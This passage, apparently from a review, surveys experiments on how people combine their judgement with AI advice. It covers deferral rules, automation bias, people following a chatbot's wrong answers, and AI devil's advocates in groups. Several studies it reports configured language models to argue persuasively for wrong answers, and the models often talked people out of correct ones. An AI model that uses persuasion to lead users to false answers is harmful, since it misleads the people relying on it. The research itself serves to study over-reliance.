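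The figures for Sol are predictions, because no participants worked with it. People who have got used to better AI since 2024 might follow Sol's confident answers more readily, which would make advice look better than it does here. Sol's real error rate is also probably well below 14%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

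Other work suggests the pattern extends beyond fact-checking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI was on average 19 points more accurate than people across several sets of questions. The best methods of combining their answers beat the AI by only 0.2 to 0.3 points overall. But on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, the combinations clearly outperformed both people and AI.

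It is hard to know which cases to give to people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares several rules for choosing between a person's answer and an AI's. On one set of 717 items, the better of two AI models scored 53.4% alone, and no rule improved on the model it was paired with. A perfect rule would have scored 70.4%. People were right about many items that the AI got wrong, some of them perhaps by luck, but the rules could not identify those items.

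### Dividing up appointments

Fact-checkers can judge each statement separately, but in some jobs one decision limits the next. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) studies the assignment of 20 patients to ten appointment times with two places each. Some patients are more likely to turn up at certain times, and giving one patient a place takes it away from another. Its system, CoMatch, assigns the patients it is most confident about and leaves the others to a person. It learns from the results how many to leave.

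The researchers tested the system with 800 online participants, who completed 6,400 tasks with fictional patients. In each task, participants had two minutes to place between 5 and 20 patients. The results were best when the algorithm placed 2 patients and the participant placed 18. The researchers had deliberately given participants better information than the algorithm, so it made sense for people to place most of the patients. The algorithm probably helped by reducing the number of decisions participants had to make in two minutes.

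The best division of work depended on the participant's skill. The most skilled 40% of participants did best with no help from the algorithm, while the middle group did best when the algorithm placed 5 patients. For the least skilled, no division worked reliably better than the others.

CoMatch should on average do at least as well as the person or the algorithm alone, because it can learn to give all the patients to either one. It gave them all to the people in the most skilled group, who therefore gained nothing from it. It also does not factor in which patients the person would find hard. Mozannar and Sontag's rule for deferral compares the person and the algorithm on each case, but it treats cases as separate, so it does not fit appointments, which depend on one another.

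### Dividing up a peer review

A company can also divide the work within a single case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied peer review, in which researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. They took 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and split the assessment of each into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. Inexpensive language models scored every aspect. A statistical model then combined those scores with human judgements on a few aspects to predict the paper's average reviewer score.

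The language models were poor reviewers on their own. GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. But its scores were useful when combined with human ones. Predictions based on the AI's scores and human judgements on three aspects had an average error of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale. The average error was 0.481 with human judgements on all ten aspects and no AI, and about 0.70 with the AI's scores alone.

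Tan and colleagues chose the aspects by estimating how much a human judgement would add to what the AI had already provided. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is:

value = (effect of the human judgement on the overall score)² × variation in that judgement that the AI cannot predict

When choosing three aspects, this method always picked claims and evidence, originality, and significance. It worked much better than picking the aspects on which the AI and people were likely to disagree most. An AI that always rates clarity one point too high disagrees with people about every paper, but a program can correct that by subtracting a point. A person adds more on aspects where the AI gives almost every paper the same mark but human reviewers' marks vary.

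The method never chose ethics because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. A serious ethical problem can matter greatly for the few papers that have one but barely affect the average error. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that a person always assess such aspects, regardless of the formula's result. In their data, this added one question per paper and hardly changed accuracy.

A language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews, and no reviewers took part in the study. The scores to be predicted came from the same reviews, which made prediction easier. When Tan and colleagues predicted other reviewers' scores, three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten gave. The study doesn't show that reviewers would save time, since they would still have to read the paper.

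### Known answers, short sessions and no accountability

Researchers can calculate accuracy only if they know the right answers, so they choose tasks that have them. The V(x) method also needs known answers to calibrate the AI and score the people, so, like Dai and Singh's model, it doesn't help with a marketing campaign. The 2024 meta-analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, and working together might help most with those.

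Most sessions were short. The median participant in the first fact-checking stage finished in 44 minutes, including training. That is long enough to measure overconfidence, but not to see whether, over several months, people learn an AI's weaknesses, grow careless or lose skills they no longer practise. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether selective automation would speed up that loss or keep people in practice by giving them the hard cases.

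Participants also had little to lose. A wrong answer cost a fact-checker 35 cents, slightly lowered their chance of a prize, and harmed nobody. A journalist who could be sued over a false statement might check claims more carefully, or might follow the AI to have an excuse.

The experiments also mostly measured average accuracy, not how serious the errors were. Under the best-performing fact-checking policy, the AI declares a statement true without human review once it puts the probability that the statement is true above 69%, so nearly a third of the statements just above that line are false. A newspaper might accept that error rate for a quiz but not for an accusation of fraud. It could use the same method with a heavier penalty for publishing something false, but it would first have to measure how often its own staff make that mistake.

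## Experiments on following wrong AI advice

The people who checked Wikipedia statements with GPT-4o's help lost accuracy mainly by trusting themselves too much. In many other experiments, people make the opposite mistake and follow wrong advice, sometimes giving up a correct answer to do so.

### Cockpits and job applications

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did much of the early work on how people follow wrong automated advice, using students in a simulated cockpit. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), some students had only the instruments, while others also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The instruments were always right. The aid was usually right, but it failed to announce some events and gave the wrong recommendation for others. Students with the aid missed more of the unannounced events than students without it, and they followed wrong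 recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

The same researchers reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Later experiments with chatbots have mostly studied wrong recommendations.

Making an AI more accurate may help less than expected, because people may check it less. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with help from a higher- or lower-quality AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications, followed its recommendations more readily, and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 100 cases and the person checking it catches half of them, so 10 get through.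 The same number get through if a better AI makes only 10 errors but the person stops checking.

### A chatbot that gives the tempting answer

Language models present wrong answers as fluently as right ones. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how people deal with this, using puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

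In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven such puzzles in a laboratory. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

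People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. The chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot caused people to answer wrongly. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer. If those who consulted the chatbot would have done as well alone as everyone else, its wrong answers reduced their correct solutions by about 26 per 100 puzzles. Most of their other errors would have happened anyway. The true reduction may be smaller, because people who enjoy hard thinking consulted the chatbot less, so those who did consult it may have been weaker at the puzzles.

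Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but still does the reasoning. The follow rates alone don't show that people stopped thinking, because someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would produce the same data as someone who copied the answer. The differences between people fit cognitive surrender better, since those who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

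### The disappearance of "I don't know"

The puzzles required an answer, but at work people can often say that they don't know and ask someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI changes how often people say they don't know. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

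| Experiment | Money at stake | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Participants chose whether to ask the AI in the first four experiments, while its answer appeared automatically in experiment 4, but the results were similar. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI only 9.2%. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that asked about it.

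Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. In the versions with money, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and "don't know" cost nothing, so answering made money on average whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Participants with AI were about 74% confident on average, so it was reasonable for them to answer, and their mistake was believing the AI.

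The mistake still cost people money. Going by the figures for experiment 2, people without AI lost an average of about 1.3 cents a question, and people with AI lost about 6.4. Some people with AI must also have abandoned answers they would have got right. That is harder to excuse than a wrong guess about a turtle, because they had some knowledge to weigh against the AI's answer.

People accustomed to better AI systems had some reason to expect good answers. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the rest. The experiments therefore don't show how often people would say "I don't know" with an AI that was usually right, when saying it less often might be an improvement.

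### Assistants with a bad record

Participants in the film experiments never found out how bad their AI was. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser, with and without being told the right answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue as persuasively as possible for the answer the researchers assigned it, right or wrong.

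The first four discussions gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most informative because the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so anyone who switched gave up a right answer they had been nearly certain of. Some students talked with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line message with its answer.

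| Adviser's record and form of advice | Switched to the wrong answer, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times, conversation | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times, conversation | 21% | 48% |
| Right four times, one-line message | 25% | 19% |
| Wrong four times, one-line message | 6% | 16% |

The adviser's record made no reliable difference when students got no feedback. When they did get feedback, they grew wary of an adviser that had been wrong, but two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer on the advice of one that had been right four times. Feedback taught them which advisers to trust, but that is little help when a usually reliable adviser makes a mistake.

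In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been close to guessing on. After four wrong answers from the adviser, 61% of students who had received feedback still switched to its answer, as did 89% of those who had not. Students this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance, and the adviser was right on half of these questions, so the figures are less alarming than they look.

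Most ordinary assistants aren't told to persuade users of a false answer, and some will back down when a user challenges them. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how persuasive a model can be than of how often its everyday mistakes will mislead users. An AI that argues against the user still carries this risk, because the persuasive skill it uses to correct a user's mistake can also convince the user of a false answer.

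### Physicians with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested whether training in AI protects professionals from following wrong advice. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians were given the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

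About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Those with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed set. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Only half of the cases in the flawed set contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 29 percentage points where they occurred, and physicians still reached the right diagnosis in about six of every ten cases with flawed advice.

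In a published reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. The trial can't test that objection, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group working without advice, so it can't show whether the physicians with the flawed set did worse than they would have alone.

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues bears on the objection because it compared GPT-5 with human advisers. When arguing for a wrong answer in the fifth discussion, the human advisers persuaded 33% of participants and GPT-5 persuaded 63%. People can mislead one another too, as the reply says, but GPT-5 did so more often. However, the human advisers were other online participants, who often knew no more than the person they were advising. A senior physician who was wrong about a diagnosis might be as persuasive as GPT-5.

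Wrong advice doesn't always make professionals' decisions worse. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Physicians treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly by adjusting fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The study's AI chose among twelve combinations of the two. On the records of 6,928 patients, its choices looked better overall than the original clinicians' but were much less reliable in some kinds of complex case.

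The researchers therefore used six complex cases, for which five sepsis experts had rated every possible plan. Each physician saw one form of AI advice and decided one case without it for comparison.

| Form of advice | Best-rated plans chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
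| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | |

Physicians given a single AI recommendation did far better than the AI would have done alone. They may also have done better than physicians without advice, but that difference could be due to chance. Some made errors by following the AI. Physicians who saw its recommendation chose that exact plan 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who hadn't seen it, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the plan was poor.

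Other physicians seem to have used a poor recommendation as a starting point, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "advice adaptation". When the AI's plan was poor, 39% of physicians chose a plan one step away from it, such as the same drugs with a different amount of fluid, compared with 26% of those without advice. The increase could be due to chance, but the neighbouring plans were much more likely to be good than plans further away. One physician reported spending more time on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

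A treatment plan can be partly right, so a physician who knows the subject can keep the useful parts. This isn't possible with a puzzle that has one right answer, where someone told that the ball costs 10 cents gains nothing by adjusting the answer to 9. This difference may be one reason these physicians did not lose accuracy, as clinicians did in Jabbour and colleagues' study when they saw wrong predictions about breathing problems.

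### What reduces the following of wrong advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, says a remedy for automation bias should aim to match scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation. An experiment must include both right and wrong advice to test whether a remedy does this, and many experiments don't include both.

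An early proposal, cognitive forcing, was to design software so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that delayed the AI's suggestion or made people ask for it. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who already enjoyed effortful thinking. Making people commit to an answer first can also reduce their use of good advice, as it did for the veterinary radiologists.

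*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested the effect of requiring students to give reasons for accepting or rejecting AI advice. Students on a data science course each wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improvement from GPT-4.1. Four were sound, and four had planted flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or a data source unrelated to the proposal. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and half also had to write a brief reason.

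In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance. One group received AI advice on every question. The other received none on two of the middle questions, and its instructions explained that the AI advised only when it judged its input beneficial. The researchers measured how often people in each group switched to the AI's answer on the last two questions.

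The table lists these results alongside Jones and colleagues' results on feedback and those of Shaw and Nave, whose third experiment combined feedback with pay for correct answers.

| Remedy | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons (Tao and colleagues) | Fell from 65% to 41% | 81% and 86%, no clear change |
| Pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | Fell from 80% to 58% | Rose from 88% to 92% |
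| Feedback on an adviser with a bad record (Jones and colleagues) | 48% without, 21% with | No data |
| Feedback on an adviser with a good record (Jones and colleagues) | 38% without, 67% with | No data |
| AI silent on some questions, self-rated experts (Wolczynski and colleagues) | No data | 38% without, 53% with |
| AI silent on some questions, other people (Wolczynski and colleagues) | No data | 73% without, 68% with |

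Written reasons and the combination of pay and feedback both reduced acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of right advice. With either one, people still accepted about half of the wrong advice they received.

The students often gave thin reasons. Many who accepted a flawed suggestion wrote something like "worth adding" or repeated the benefit the AI had claimed. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same few words. Still, the students rejected flawed suggestions more often than sound ones, so having to write a reason seems to have made them look more closely, even when the reason was perfunctory.

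Whether writing reasons is worth the effort depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half of the suggestions in this experiment were flawed by design. If only one in ten were flawed, writing reasons for 100 decisions would keep out two or three flawed suggestions. Among students who didn't just accept everything, those who had to give reasons took about 22 seconds longer per suggestion, or about 37 minutes for 100. That might be worthwhile for a grant application or a contract, but not for spelling corrections.

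In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people worked on the puzzles, and about half of them received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, along with immediate feedback. This group rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and accepted more of its right ones than the other participants did. Because the chatbot was right or wrong at random, they could learn from the feedback that it made mistakes, but not which answer to doubt next. They must therefore have worked on the puzzles themselves.

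Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles even without the chatbot. Accuracy rose from 42% to 64% on a puzzle that participants had to solve alone, and from 31% to 46% when the chatbot was wrong, so the gap widened from 12 points to 19. People followed fewer wrong answers, but the ones they followed were more likely to replace a correct answer of their own.

Paying people without giving them feedback had a smaller effect. In the film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues found that money made people ask the AI slightly less often and raised their share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points. With AI, they still answered at most 17% of questions correctly, compared with at least 27% without it. Because the AI was nearly always wrong, these experiments can't show whether money would also have made people reject good advice. The researchers see a parallel with the students in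 the cockpit who had to account for their accuracy.

Wolczynski and colleagues studied the opposite problem, people ignoring good advice, in an experiment where all the advice was sound. The roughly one in four participants who rated their own financial skill highest accepted advice 15 points more often when the AI had given none on some earlier questions. They also reported less mental effort, perhaps because they had fewer disagreements to think through. Everyone else accepted advice 5 points less often, which could be due to chance.

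Higher acceptance wasn't always an improvement, because each question had two good options and the AI sometimes recommended switching from one to the other. The experiment also doesn't show whether the self-rated experts would have become more open to wrong advice. A real system would be designed to withhold advice that was likely to be wrong, so the advice it gave would be better on average. But people who then trusted all of it would be more likely to follow the wrong advice that remained.

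### How people can trust AI too much and too little

People gave too little weight to the AI's advice in the fact-checking experiment, but they followed wrong AI advice in the experiments with puzzles and films. These results are compatible, because a person can give an AI's advice too little weight and still follow it when it is wrong.

The fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence 0.8 times the weight it deserved and their own evidence 1.6 times. Suppose someone with those weights leans toward yes on a question where yes and no started out equally likely. The AI, using different evidence, puts the chance of no at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A person who weighed both sets of evidence correctly would switch to no unless their own evidence favored yes by more than 4 to 1.

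Independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplying their odds, so a person who counts their own evidence twice as heavily as the AI's is squaring the odds from their own evidence. Their evidence of 2 to 1 then feels as strong as the AI's 4 to 1. They therefore follow the AI only when their own evidence puts the chance of yes below 67%, although they should follow it up to 80%.

| Chance of yes on the person's own evidence | Best response | What the person does |
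|---|---|---|
| 60% | Follow the AI | Follows it |
| 75% | Follow the AI | Holds out |
| 90% | Hold out | Holds out |

Suppose a person should be 75% confident in an AI's answer but is only 60% confident. They are under-reliant, but they still follow the AI, which is their best choice. If the AI turns out to be wrong, a researcher will record over-reliance. An experiment in which the AI is always wrong will therefore find over-reliance even among people who give its advice less weight than it deserves.

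How much people rely on an AI's advice depends a lot on what they already know. Hardly anyone remembers the colour of a cartoon turtle, so almost any answer from an AI will outweigh what they know. The fact-checkers could search the web, and they overrated what they found. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern within their own experiments. Conversations persuaded 84% of people on the questions they were least sure about, compared with 42% on those they had answered correctly with the most confidence.

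People's belief that they know the subject has a similar effect. In the finance experiment, when the AI advised on every question, self-rated experts accepted 38% of its advice and everyone else accepted 73%. The advice was equally sound for both groups.

The form of the advice also matters. The fact-checkers saw only a probability and still had to decide for themselves. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave an answer and a reason for it, so accepting the answer saved work. In the experiment with confident students, conversations led 42% of them to give up a right answer, compared with only 17% for one-line messages.

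Conversation can also favor correct advice. In the same experiment, on earlier questions that students had answered confidently, advisers who disagreed with them and gave no feedback won 81% of arguments when they were right and 48% when they were wrong. Advisers who sent one-line messages had no such advantage when they were right. Unlike a bare answer, an argument gives people who know something about the subject a chance to find the flaw in it.

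The choice of questions also affects whether following the AI looks foolish. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than most people would expect of an assistant they use at work. Yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those working alone, because it helped more when it was right than it hurt when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy, it would need to be right only 36% of the time for them to do as well as they would alone.

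With pay and feedback, that figure rises to about 53%, because people who try harder solve more puzzles on their own and have more to lose from bad advice. The same assistant can therefore help careless workers but harm careful ones. To find out which effect it will get, a company has to test its own staff on a realistic mix of cases, including ordinary ones where the AI is right.

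## Experiments with AI that disagrees

People often accept wrong advice because nothing prompts them to doubt it. An assistant that disagrees with them or with another AI could prompt that doubt, but it could also give them more wrong advice. Research on groups of people helps explain why an objection might improve a decision even when the objector is mistaken.

### Disagreement in human groups

Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and to settle early on whichever option most members liked at the start. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member has facts the others lack and the best option becomes clear only when the group pools them. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, used such a task, asking groups of three to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Participants first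 picked a favourite on their own, and the researchers then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed about the favourite.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all preferred a wrong candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
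| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the facts and talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 54% and 15 minutes for groups that agreed. One group that agreed compared favourites and stopped without mentioning any facts.

Disagreement therefore seems to help even when everyone is wrong, because it keeps people talking long enough for missing facts to come out. But the evidence is thin. The difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance, and a 1985 experiment that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe found no such benefit. A dissenter who was right helped much more.

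An AI that objects might prolong a discussion in the same way. But it can add facts only if it has some the group lacks, which is unlikely when it reads the same case notes as everyone else.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A group whose members all agree can appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured option whatever they think of it. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk say past research found that groups perform better with a devil's advocate than with methods that involve no conflict. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that an assigned advocate reduces bias in group decisions, but less than real disagreement does.

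Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that ruled out the possibility that assigned advocates argue less well than people who mean what they say. Each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. In some sessions, one of the three argued for a much higher payment than the others wanted. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked for it, but both groups heard the same arguments.

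*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) summarises an earlier comparison of sincere and assigned dissent, which suggested that people facing a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view. In the paper's own experiment, a sincere dissenter led people to more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did, even when people knew that the advocate really held the view being argued. The Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* offers one explanation: nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending.

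These results are discouraging for AI, because a language model instructed to take the other side is also an assigned advocate. If people discount an argument because they know someone assigned it, better wording won't help much. An AI does avoid one drawback of the role, which is that a colleague who keeps objecting may become unpopular and lose friends.

### Three AI devil's advocates

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test of a language model as a devil's advocate. In the experiment, 350 online participants, in 120 groups of two or three, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction alone and then saw one from a program called RiskComp. The group then discussed the case in a chat and took a final vote.

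In most groups, GPT-3.5 joined the chat as devil's advocate. Depending on the group, it argued against either the majority's first prediction or RiskComp's, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion. RiskComp was right on only about 56% of the cases in the experiment. It did worst on Black defendants with few earlier offences, whom the researchers had deliberately left out of its training data.

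*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI meant to help a person who was outnumbered. The 96 participants, all Korean, worked in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" to choose a team leader and a contractor. Their instructions led seniors to prefer the safe option and juniors the bold one. Seniors also had a say over the junior's bonus, which gave the junior a reason to keep quiet.

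Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior member could also privately send objections to GPT-4o, which reworded them and posted them as its own.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) tested an arguing AI agent on individuals. In the study, 45 design students worked on improving a city website where residents report potholes and similar problems. After making a first draft, 15 students reviewed their work unaided, 15 followed written prompts about conflicts between the people the website would affect, and 15 received eight objections that the agent wrote from those people's points of view. Students in the third group could steer the last four objections by marking which of the earlier ones were useful.

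### Effects on the decisions

Of the four devil's advocates that Chiang and colleagues tested, only the one that argued against RiskComp and replied throughout made groups more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was small, probably no more than about 7 percentage points, and barely reached statistical significance. With four advocates tested, there was up to a one-in-five chance that at least one would appear to make a difference by luck.

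The gain also came mainly from the kinds of cases RiskComp was built for. None of the advocates clearly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, though this is what a group most needs a critic of its AI to do.

The successful advocate argued against RiskComp on every case, so it supported the wrong answer more than half the time and can't have worked by being right. It may have worked by making people think for longer, since groups that had it wrote about 200 more words in their discussions.

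That advocate questioned another AI's advice, so it resembles the remedies for over-reliance more than an assistant that challenges people. The advocates that argued against the group's own majority did challenge people, but had no clear effect on accuracy.

The groups of seniors and juniors made decisions that had no right answer, so the experiment can show only whose preference won. The final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and Lee and colleagues say the AI's counterarguments left the outcomes largely unchanged. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

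Private messaging may even have weakened the junior's case. Research on human groups finds that sincere dissenters are the most effective kind, and the junior was sincere, but the seniors saw the objection as coming from a program.

The design students did change their work. The table shows the average number of ideas per student that were edited or added in the second draft.

| | Unaided review | Written prompts | AI objections |
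|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Ideas added | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

One student had planned a chatbot that would resolve every enquiry. The agent objected that older residents might not use smartphones or computers, and the student changed the plan so the chatbot would refer people to the city's call centre.

Students who received the AI's objections edited significantly more ideas than those who worked unaided, but not significantly more than those with written prompts. A page of good questions might therefore have much of the same effect as the agent. Han and Martelaro counted the changes but did not have anyone judge whether the designs improved, and an edit made to satisfy an imaginary resident could make a website worse.

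### Effects on how participants felt

The groups with the most accurate predictions in Chiang and colleagues' experiment rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups where the advocate only criticised RiskComp at the start. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups without an advocate did (3.8 against 4.4). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable. If a company chose among the four advocates by asking users how the work had gone, it might well reject the only one that helped.

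Among the juniors, feelings changed although the decisions hardly did. These are their average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | No AI | AI posts counterarguments | AI also passes on the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Juniors liked having an AI that also argued with the seniors, and one said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. When the AI presented the juniors' own objections and the seniors dismissed them, the juniors felt worse than with no AI. Only 12 juniors worked with each version of the AI, so the exact figures are uncertain.

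The design students mostly enjoyed the agent's objections, although the researchers had deliberately made its tone adversarial. One student was discouraged because the agent seemed to find fault with everything. Students who had the agent or the written prompts reported reconsidering what makes a design effective at 5.5 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.0 for those who worked unaided.

Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a challenge has worked. The juniors were happier with the process even though the seniors still usually got what they wanted. The groups predicting reoffending became slightly more accurate but less satisfied with their performance.

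### Contradicting a self-diagnosis

Most people use an assistant alone rather than in a group. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested how individuals respond when an AI contradicts them about a medical problem. Each of the 81 participants, most of them under 35, read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a spoken AI recommendation with a brief reason, and chose and rated again. The researchers set the AI to agree with the participant in half of the cases and contradict them in the other half.

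| | AI agreed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide again | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

It made no clear difference whether the voice sounded human or robotic.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret these results as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. The average confidence ratings are weaker evidence of this bias than they seem, because people who changed their diagnosis were rating a different one the second time.

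Suppose someone gives their first diagnosis a 60% chance and each of two alternatives 20%, and believes the AI picks the right one 70% of the time. If the AI agrees, they should become 88% confident. If it names an alternative, they should switch to that alternative with 54% confidence. Their confidence in their chosen diagnosis would rise by 28 points after agreement and fall by only 6 after contradiction, even though they weighed the evidence correctly.

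Participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted them provide better evidence of bias. In the same example, someone who starts out 80% confident should keep their diagnosis after a contradiction, but their confidence should drop to 59%, a bigger change than the rise to 95% if the AI agrees. In the experiment, participants who kept their diagnosis lowered their confidence by only 0.36 points, much less than confidence rose when the AI agreed.

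The experiment can't show whether people switched more often when the AI was right, because the researchers, who are not medical professionals, did not score any diagnosis as correct. The AI's recommendation depended only on what the participant had chosen. The experiment is evidence that being contradicted by an AI leads people to change their diagnoses, but not that the new diagnoses are better.

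In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where the tasks did have right answers, conversational advisers won more arguments when they were right, but people still gave in many times when the advisers were wrong.

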